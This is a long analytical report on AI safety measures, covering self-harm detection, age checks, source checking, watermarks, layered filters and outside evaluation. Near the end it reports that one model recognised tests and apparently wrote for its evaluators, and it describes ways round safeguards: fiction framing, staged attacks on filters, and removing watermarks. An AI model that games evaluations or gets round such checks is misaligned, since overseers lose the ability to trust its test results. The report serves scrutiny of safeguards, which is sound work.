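According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam sent, which showed preparations for his suicide, scored 0% for self-harm. An image of an everyday object may look harmless on its own, but someone who had read the earlier messages would have understood this one immediately.

One way to take account of earlier messages is to keep a running total that slowly fades. If pₜ is the score of message t, the total could be

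Sₜ = 0.9 × Sₜ₋₁ + pₜ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is a running total that shrinks by a tenth before each new score is added, and that the system alerts someone when S reaches 3. If a user sends a series of messages that each score 0.5, S passes 3 at the ninth message, whereas a rule that reacts only to single scores above 0.9 would never respond. If the user then sends a photograph that scores zero, S falls by only a tenth, so the system still treats the conversation as serious. A real system would also need to react at once to a single very alarming message. A novelist writing about suicide would set off the same alert, so the company still has to decide what the alert should do.

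OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may weaken over a long conversation. The model might correctly recommend a helpline at first but later give an answer that breaks the rules. The company also admitted that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a summary of press coverage. A user could get round the safeguards by presenting the request as fiction.

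Dependence is even harder to detect from individual messages, because each one may be harmless. The Raines allege that Adam was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, and that its flattery and its memory of earlier conversations were meant to keep him using it. To notice dependence, a company has to look at time spent, late-night use and whether the user has stopped mentioning other people. Those are also measures of a successful product, so staff whose job is to increase use have little reason to treat them as warnings.

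### What happens after a flag

After a conversation is flagged, a company can show a helpline number, switch to a more careful model, end the conversation, ask a person to review it, or contact a parent or the emergency services. Each step helps some people and may harm others. A call to the police can save a life, but fear of such a call may stop someone from talking about suicidal thoughts.

The Raines want the court to order OpenAI to end conversations that mention suicide or self-harm, check users' ages, provide parental controls and undergo quarterly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. They allege that ChatGPT refused such conversations until May 2024, when OpenAI instructed it to continue them. Ending every such conversation seems too crude, since it would cut off bereaved relatives and people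 asking for help. Continuing is defensible only if the model reliably withholds information about methods, which the parents say ChatGPT failed to do.

Human review is difficult at this scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would require about 5,000 full-time trained reviewers. OpenAI could afford this, but many users would object to strangers reading their most private conversations, so companies tend to reserve review for the most serious cases.

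### Age checks and parental controls

After the Raines sued, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards in long conversations and easier access to emergency services (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025 it introduced parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours of use, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress and a reviewer agrees. OpenAI had previously said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, but now said it might contact the authorities if a minor was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents.

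These controls work only for families that set them up. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, bypassed them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. In January 2026 OpenAI therefore began estimating users' ages from signals such as when they are active and how old the account is. Users who seem to be under 18 get a more restricted version, and adults misjudged as minors can prove their age.

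Age estimates involve a trade-off between missing minors and wrongly flagging adults. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its estimates catch 90% of the minors but wrongly flag 5% of the adults. The service would treat 10,000 minors as adults and ask 45,000 adults to prove their age.

Evidence that these measures protect people is limited and comes mostly from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. The test measures what the model writes, so it doesn't show whether fewer people come to harm.

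Lawsuits against OpenAI have continued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, opens by disputing a statement from the company's page on parental controls. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more cases against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. New lawsuits are weak evidence of how well the new controls work, because the events behind them may have happened before OpenAI introduced the controls.

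Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, went further. After lawsuits over the deaths of young users, it announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited them to two hours a day, then closed the feature to them in late November. This avoids having to judge each message, and is probably the safer choice for a product designed around emotional attachment. But it depends on the age check as much as OpenAI's controls do, and a lonely teenager may move to a service with no safeguards. The company reduced the hours first so that teenagers who had come to rely on the conversations would not lose them suddenly.

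### Checking answers against sources

Users usually want companies to prevent false statements, so they don't usually try to get around the controls. False statements are still hard to prevent because language models write them as fluently as true ones.

Many products now search for documents first and have the model answer from them. A further check can then compare the answer with those documents:

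1. A program splits the answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it finds the passage that the answer cites.
3. A second model judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.
4. The system removes or rewrites unsupported claims, or marks them for the user.

The third step is the most important. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Mr Lind, an invented accountant, and it replies that Lind was convicted of fraud in 2019 and links to a newspaper article. The article exists, but it reports that a company director was convicted of fraud that year after Lind, the company's accountant, gave evidence against him.

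| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the link lead to a real article? | Yes |
| Does the article mention Lind, fraud and 2019? | Yes |
| Does it report that Lind was convicted? | No, he was a witness |

A program that only tests links or matches keywords would approve this answer. A reader might too, since a citation makes a sentence look reliable and most people don't click on it. The correct response is to rewrite the claim or leave it out. Even the full check can fail if the second model misreads the passage or the newspaper is wrong.

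In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. A company can't correct a sentence inside a model as it would on a web page. By late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write his name. This prevented the false claim, but it also blocked true statements about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood.

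### Teaching models to abstain

If no source settles a question, the best answer may be "I don't know". Researchers led by Adam Kalai at OpenAI argued in 2025 that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. These tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

They proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a chosen probability, and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t at 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would expect

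0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

points from answering and zero from abstaining, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, the same guess would earn an average of 0.6 points.

Abstaining can greatly reduce a model's errors, according to OpenAI's own figures. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking based only on correct answers would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many mistakes. Users may also prefer o4-mini, because a chatbot that often admits ignorance seems less clever.

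### Error rates and invented court cases

Independent tests have found high error rates even when models can search for sources. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

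Stanford researchers tested legal research tools that answer from a database of real cases. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions, though some of the vendors had advertised their products as free of invented citations. These tests are from 2024 and 2025 and the products have changed since, so the figures don't show how often today's models are wrong. The tests are still good evidence that giving a model real documents doesn't guarantee a true answer.

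Lawyers have had the most public trouble with false statements from AI models. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which a court had dealt with invented material from AI.

In an £89 million claim against a Qatari bank in England, 18 of the 45 court decisions cited did not exist. The client had used AI for the research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Some of the real decisions did not contain the passages quoted from them or did not support the argument. Looking up each case by name would have exposed the 18, but finding the other errors required reading the decisions. The High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who submit false citations risk contempt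 proceedings.

### Blocking verbatim copies

Detecting copying is easier than checking facts, because a filter only has to compare the answer with a stored collection of protected text or code. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot offers a filter that compares each suggestion, together with the surrounding code, with public code on GitHub, and can hide the suggestion if about 150 characters match. It can instead show the match with a link to the original and its licence, so that the programmer can keep the suggestion and comply with the licence terms.

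Such a filter catches only what is in its collection, and small changes can defeat it. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model with a perfect filter against exact copies could still reproduce memorised text with slight changes, such as putting it in capital letters. Looser matching catches more of these copies but also blocks more standard phrases and routine code that nobody owns.

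## Labels and watermarks on generated content

Companies mark generated content so that people can still recognise it as generated after it leaves the product that made it. Filters and staff review deal with content that a company doesn't want its model to produce, but much generated content is harmless until someone passes it off as real. For example, a picture of a flooded railway station made to illustrate a novel can frighten commuters if someone posts it as news.

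### Four ways to recognise a generated picture

A visible label is a notice that people can see, such as an "AI" icon in the corner of a picture. Signed metadata is a record stored in the file alongside the picture, with a digital signature that shows who wrote the record and whether the file has changed since. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content that a matching program can find, such as tiny changes to many pixels. An after-the-fact detector is a classifier that looks for features typical of generated content, so it needs no mark.

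Suppose someone generates the picture of the station, crops it, captures the result as a screenshot and posts the screenshot on a social network.

| Step | Visible label | Signed metadata | Watermark | After-the-fact detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | In the corner | In the file | In the pixels | Gives an estimate |
| Cropped | Gone if the crop removes the corner | Survives only if the editing program supports it | Usually survives | Still gives an estimate |
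| Screenshot | Still gone | Gone, because the screenshot is a new file | Often survives, but weaker | May be less accurate |
| Reposted | Returns only if the platform adds one | Still gone | Readable with the right detector | May be less accurate |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks companies to put both signed metadata and a watermark in pictures, audio and video. It makes after-the-fact detectors optional because its drafters didn't think them mature enough to meet the legal requirements.

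### C2PA metadata and why it disappears

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Google, Meta and Microsoft help to run. The EU code doesn't name the standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, believes that no other technology meets the code's criteria. It works like this:

1. The image generator writes a record of which program made the picture and when.
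2. It computes a fingerprint of the picture and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. Anyone's software can check the signature against the company's public certificate, compute the fingerprint again and see whether the two fingerprints match.

An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, such as "cropped". If someone alters the picture with other software, the fingerprints no longer match, which reveals the tampering. The signature can't stop anyone from deleting the whole record, however.

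Platforms usually delete metadata by accident. They typically shrink and compress an uploaded picture, then save it as a new file without the metadata. They also have a good reason to remove some metadata, since it can reveal where someone lives. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, complained that a draft of the EU code ignored privacy in its rules on signed metadata. The final version encourages companies to leave sensitive information out.

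Even when the metadata survives, a platform may not check for the standard it uses. IPTC explains that Meta's image generator marks pictures with a field from IPTC's own, older standard, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of Meta's pictures as generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't.

### How often platforms label marked content

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. The Washington Post ran a similar test with a single generated video. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, no platform the Post tested kept the video's C2PA record, and only YouTube showed any notice. The notice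 didn't mention AI, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but the results were still inconsistent.

An AI-generated post gets a label only if four steps succeed: the generator adds a mark, the mark survives the upload, the platform checks for that kind of mark, and the platform displays a label. If each step worked 75% of the time, only about 32% of posts would be labeled. Improving a watermark therefore achieves little if platforms don't check for it.

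People can also check a picture themselves if they know which company's tool to use. In August 2026, just after the EU's marking rules began to apply, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

### How SynthID-Text hides a watermark

Text copied from a chat has no file to hold metadata, so it has to rely on a watermark. Google's watermarks for text, images, audio and video all carry the name SynthID. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the version for text, which hides a pattern in the model's choice of words:

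1. A program combines a secret key with the last four tokens of the text to produce a random-looking number.
2. From this number it gives every possible next token a series of scores, each 0 or 1. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same scores.
3. The model draws several candidates for the next token, using its normal probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
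4. The candidates compete in pairs. The higher first score wins in the first round, the higher second score in the second round, and so on, with ties broken at random. The last one left becomes the next token.
5. To check a text later, a detector uses the key to work out the scores of all its tokens again, then averages them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text averages more.

Suppose a model has to continue "The trains stopped because of heavy". It draws eight candidates for a tournament with three rounds:

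| Candidate | Times drawn | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| rain | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| fog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that in the first round snow beats rain, snow beats another snow, fog beats rain, and snow beats rain again. In the second round, snow beats another snow and fog beats snow. In the third, snow beats fog and becomes the next word. Snow's three scores average 0.67, which is a little evidence of a watermark.

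A different set of four preceding tokens would produce different scores, and "rain" or "fog" might be chosen instead. On average over all possible scores, each word is chosen exactly as often as it would be without a watermark.

### Why short or predictable text carries little signal

The tournament can favour high scores only if the candidates differ. If two candidates are different words, at least one of them has a first score of 1 three times in four, so the winner's score averages 0.75. If they are the same word, there is nothing to choose between and the average stays at 0.5. With d as the probability that two draws differ,

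average first score = 0.5 + d/4.

If the model gives snow a probability of 50%, rain 35% and fog 15%, then d is about 0.6 and the average is 0.65. If it is 99% sure of one word, d is about 0.02 and the average is 0.505, almost the same as in ordinary text. After "2 + 2 =", the model has no real choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses this example to explain why computer code, which often has to be exact, carries less of a watermark than prose.

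Length matters because averages of a few scores vary a lot by chance. If only the first score of each word is counted, an average of 0.65 or more would occur in about one in six ten-word samples of human writing, but in fewer than one in 50,000 samples of 200 words. For the very predictable text, which averages 0.505, a detector would need 900 times as much text for the same confidence. Google's system generally uses 30 rounds instead of one, which gives more evidence per word, although each extra round adds less.

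The EU code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words, because watermarks are too unreliable in text that short. Fake quotations and social media posts are usually shorter than that.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two of the experts who led the drafting of the EU code reject, for all but very short texts, some critics' claim that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. The evidence supports the experts. Google compared about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot with and without the watermark, and users' approval and disapproval rates differed by no more than 0.02%. However, Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark makes a model's answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

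### What a text watermark proves

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists it as working on nearly all current and older Claude models. A positive test for the watermark means that Claude probably chose many of the words, though the ideas may have come from someone else.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release could carry an AI mark because someone used Claude to tidy or translate it. This is a real problem for translations, where Claude chooses every word, but less of one for proofreading, since correcting a few commas leaves almost nothing to detect.

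A negative result proves even less, because the text might be too short or come from another company's model with a different key. Most readers can't run the test themselves. The EU code generally requires free public detectors, but it lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts. Anthropic offers its own only to organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and to some business customers.

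### Detection after editing

Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so changing one token spoils up to five scores. If an editor changes one token in ten at random, about 59% of the scores survive (0.9⁵), and detection requires nearly three times as much text for the same confidence. If the editor changes three in ten, only 17% survive, and detection requires about 35 times as much text.

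Experiments also suggest that editing weakens a watermark but does not always destroy it. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a related method on passages that people had paraphrased. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark when set to allow one false alarm in 100,000.

The choice of detector matters too. Google's researchers also designed one that learns from examples instead of just averaging scores. *TextSeal* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, found that this detector was much less accurate on kinds of text missing from its training data.

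Determined users can remove marks from text and pictures. The EU code asks companies to make marks withstand cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning. Until common benchmarks exist, companies may test this by their own standards. People may also try to forge a mark, for example to discredit a genuine photograph.

### False accusations by detectors

After-the-fact detectors can catch text from any model, but they make the more damaging mistake of attributing human writing to AI. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford gave seven detectors 91 English essays that Chinese students had written for a language test. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of them to AI, although they were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren. A likely reason is that the detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words.

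Some detectors have improved greatly. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested, Pangram, wrongly flagged almost no medium-length or longer human texts. But even a low error rate affects many people when a detector is widely used. When Vanderbilt University switched off a detector in 2023, it calculated that a false-positive rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before.

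An important advantage of watermarks is that a student who has never seen the secret key can match its scores only by luck, however simple her English is. The company can calculate how often this will happen and set the threshold accordingly. A school should still treat a positive result as a reason to talk to the student, who may have used the model only to translate her own draft.

### The law in December 2026

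The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. People and companies that use a system professionally must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending law gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 7% maximum that some reports mentioned applies to the separate ban on sexual images of real people.

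The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector for a piece of content, for instance through a shared service.

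Enforcement has barely begun. Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, is the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata since 1 September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers providers with more than a million monthly users, and lawmakers postponed its start from January to August 2026.

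| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; older systems 2 December 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio, video | Metadata in generated files | Images, audio, video |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some published text | Content that could mislead the public | Provider must offer users the option |
| Platforms | Code encourages them to keep metadata | Must check metadata and label posts | Large platforms must show origin data from 2027 |

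China's rules deal most directly with the failures that Indicator found, because they make platforms responsible for reading the marks. If a file has no metadata but the platform detects signs of AI, the platform must label the post as suspected AI content. This catches more generated content, but it also wrongly labels some genuine posts, as after-the-fact detectors do.

The EU's rules for visible labels leave a large gap because they don't cover private individuals. Someone who posts an AI-generated picture of a flooded station as a hoax has no duty under the AI Act to label it. Any label then depends on the picture carrying a hidden mark and on a platform detecting that mark.

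### What labels do to belief and sharing

Labels can make people doubt true statements as well as false ones. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. A "false" label had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume that "AI-generated" meant a model had written the whole article without supervision.

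In other cases, labels change very little. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford had 1,601 Americans read AI-generated arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the text, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were or how willing people were to share them.

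The difference probably depends on what a reader needs to know. The origin of a news photograph matters because the photograph is supposed to be evidence that something happened, whereas a policy argument can be equally good or bad whoever wrote it.

### Does marking reduce deception?

The argument that it does needs five premises:

1. People who spread deceptive content use systems that mark it.
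2. The marks survive until the content reaches its audience.
3. Someone detects the marks and shows a label that people notice.
4. The label makes people less likely to believe a false claim.
5. Unlabelled fakes don't gain enough credibility to cancel the benefit.

Watermarking depends on people using a generator that adds the mark. Careless people and many casual hoaxers do, because they use whatever chatbot or image generator they already have, but a serious deceiver can run an open-weight model without the watermark. WITNESS asked for stronger rules on open-weight models, but under the final code, free and open-source systems need only a note in their documentation advising users not to remove metadata.

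The audits show that the second and third premises often fail, though mostly because of problems that platforms could fix. The fourth holds better for pictures presented as evidence than for persuasive text. Even with such pictures, people can't learn from a label reading only "AI" whether the claim is true.

One objection to labelling generated content is that people who get used to seeing labels may take a missing label as a sign that something is real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this effect with fact-checking labels in 2020. Without any labels, people were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16% of those, but 36% of the false headlines without one.

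When a platform labels few generated pictures, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are generated, and the platform labels a third of the generated ones, as in Indicator's first audit. Of the 900 unlabelled pictures, 200 (22%) are generated, which is not much lower than the 30% in the whole feed, so anyone who trusts unlabelled pictures will often be wrong. If the platform labelled 90% of the generated pictures, only 30 of the 730 unlabelled ones (4%) would be generated, and trusting them would usually be reasonable. But those 30 would come disproportionately from people who had avoided or removed the marks, who are more likely than others to be trying to deceive.

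Defenders of marking reply that companies can label genuine content too. In Pennycook's experiment, unlabelled false headlines lost their extra credibility when some true headlines carried a "true" label, because a missing label no longer suggested that fact-checkers had approved the headline. The equivalent for pictures is a camera that signs each photograph with C2PA metadata. Some cameras and phones already do this, and California will require makers of new devices to offer it from 2028. Detectors can also report "no mark found" instead of "not AI".

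The reply is convincing for news organisations, which can buy such cameras and keep the metadata intact on their own websites. It is less convincing for a bystander who films a police beating on an old phone. Her genuine video has no signature, so a platform that checks only for marks can't tell it from an unmarked fake made with an open-weight model.

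## Combining the measures and checking them from outside

Taking a screenshot of a picture destroys its signed metadata but often leaves its watermark intact, so the EU's code of practice calls for both. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for combining several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

### The arithmetic of several layers

Suppose a company protects a chatbot with refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each layer misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, so that getting past one doesn't change the odds of getting past the next, the chance that an attack gets through is

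0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000.

That figure depends heavily on the layers being independent. Suppose instead that 1% of attacks use a trick that beats all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 9.1% of the rest. The share that gets through is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011,

about eleven times as high. If 5% of attacks beat all three layers, about 5% get through, so the second and third layers together only halve the number of successes. A company that tested each layer separately would measure the same 10% in all these cases, so it has to test the layers together.

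Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Protection | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| Three layers, 1% of attacks beat all | 1.1% | 66% | Almost 100% |
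| Three layers, 5% of attacks beat all | 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Limiting how many times an attacker can try can help as much as adding another layer. With three independent layers, an attacker whose account is closed after ten attempts has a 1% chance of success, though the attacker can open a new account.

An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request needs far fewer attempts. Getting past all three independent layers at once takes 1,000 attempts on average, but an attacker who can work on them one at a time, keeping whatever beat the previous layer, needs about 10 for each, or 30 in total.

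Ian McKenzie and colleagues tested a staged attack like this in *STACK* (2025), on a system they built from a model and two filters. The filters stopped all the ordinary attacks the team tried on a set of questions about catastrophic misuse. The staged attack succeeded on 71% of the questions. A version the team prepared without access to the target system succeeded on 33%. A company can make such attacks harder by showing the same notice whichever layer blocks a request. Users would still know that something had been blocked.

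### Measures that fail together

Two safeguards add the most protection when an attacker needs different methods to defeat them.

| Pair | Where one helps the other | What defeats both |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and an answer filter | A jailbreak may persuade the model without fooling the filter | Running the weights elsewhere, without the filter, and fine-tuning away the refusals |
| Filtering training data and circuit breaking | Circuit breaking still works when the prompt contains the missing facts | Fine-tuning, then supplying the facts |
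| Separate filters for requests and answers | An innocent-looking question may get an obviously harmful answer | A code that makes both look harmless |
| Metadata and a watermark | A watermark can survive a screenshot | A generator that adds neither, or a platform that checks for neither |
| Behavioural tests and written reasoning | The reasoning may reveal a motive that the answer hides | A model that recognises the test and writes for its examiners |
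| An explanation and a human reviewer | The reviewer may notice an absurd reason | A wrong answer with a plausible reason |

Few studies have measured such combinations. *Deep Ignorance* measured data filtering combined with circuit breaking, and Anthropic's researchers found that their probe and separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. For most other pairs, the table is based on how each measure works and on tests of each measure alone.

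Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models. But Argon also mentioned much more often that it was being tested, and when asked whether it was in a test, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real. Reading Argon's reasoning as well as its answers could not show whether it was, because the model might have adapted both for the evaluators.

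Human review is often less independent than it looks. A loan officer who sees the model's recommendation before reading the file tends to repeat the model's mistakes. Her review would be more independent if she made her own decision first, though this would take more work.

### What an outsider can know

People outside a company have to judge its safeguards from evidence of very different quality:

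- The company says that it has a safeguard. OpenAI's statement that it uses "a variety of techniques" to process its data tells readers neither what the techniques are nor whether they work.
- The company publishes the result of its own test. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the test private, so nobody else can repeat it.
- An outsider runs a test on the company's terms, usually with limited time and access. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4.
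- An outsider works with much the same information as the company's own staff, such as internal models, training records and unpublished reports.

Unpublished reports can differ from public ones. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up in research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that put the central estimate just under two. The private version said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both versions were defensible, but only someone who had read both could see how much the public wording left out.

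### Ratings of transparency and safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, started in 2023 by a Stanford-led team, scores companies on what they disclose. For the first edition, the researchers defined 100 indicators, scored ten companies using public information, and let the companies contest their scores before publication. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did, some including previously unpublished information.

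*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies, so part of the fall may not reflect a loss of transparency.

One indicator in the index covers how a company acquires its training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for it, although the company had said that its data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. That statement names broad sources but doesn't explain how OpenAI obtained the data. The index measures only disclosure, so a company that describes a weak safeguard in detail could outscore one that doesn't disclose a strong safeguard.

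The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to measure safety practice itself. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each area, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

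| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies rated both times, four got a lower grade, three got the same grade and only Meta got a higher one. OpenAI's lower grade may mean very little, because its score was 0.02 short of the score needed to keep its C+. A single reviewer grading it one step higher throughout would have made up the difference. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

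The panel gave low marks partly because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. It also questioned the companies' reliance on studying models' internals and written reasoning, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The warning is fair, given that the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that OpenAI's classifier flagged hundreds of his messages and that nothing stopped the conversations.

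Companies can object that the index misses work they don't publish. Google DeepMind said something similar about the July 2025 edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reports and what companies disclose, so a secretive company may get a worse grade than its safeguards deserve. The institute's survey gave companies a chance to fill such gaps, and five of the nine answered it.

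Some of the indicators are also open to question. Two of them record whether the company took part in that survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised in October 2025. Neither shows whether a product is safe. The index does include some test results and covers watermarking, privacy and the protection of safeguards against fine-tuning, but a customer can't tell from an overall grade whether any particular safeguard works.

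### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough: (1) a model can do serious harm inside the company before release; (2) many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model; and (3) a model may recognise that it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Apollo argues that testing a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

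For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided METR with their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, but they also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

In October, Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally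 privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September too. The programme that the company described on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It gives four organisations separate assignments:

| Assessor at OpenAI | Assignment | Publication and main limits |
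|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's control | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run; a test of the company's monitoring may follow |
| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Nothing published about models used only inside OpenAI |
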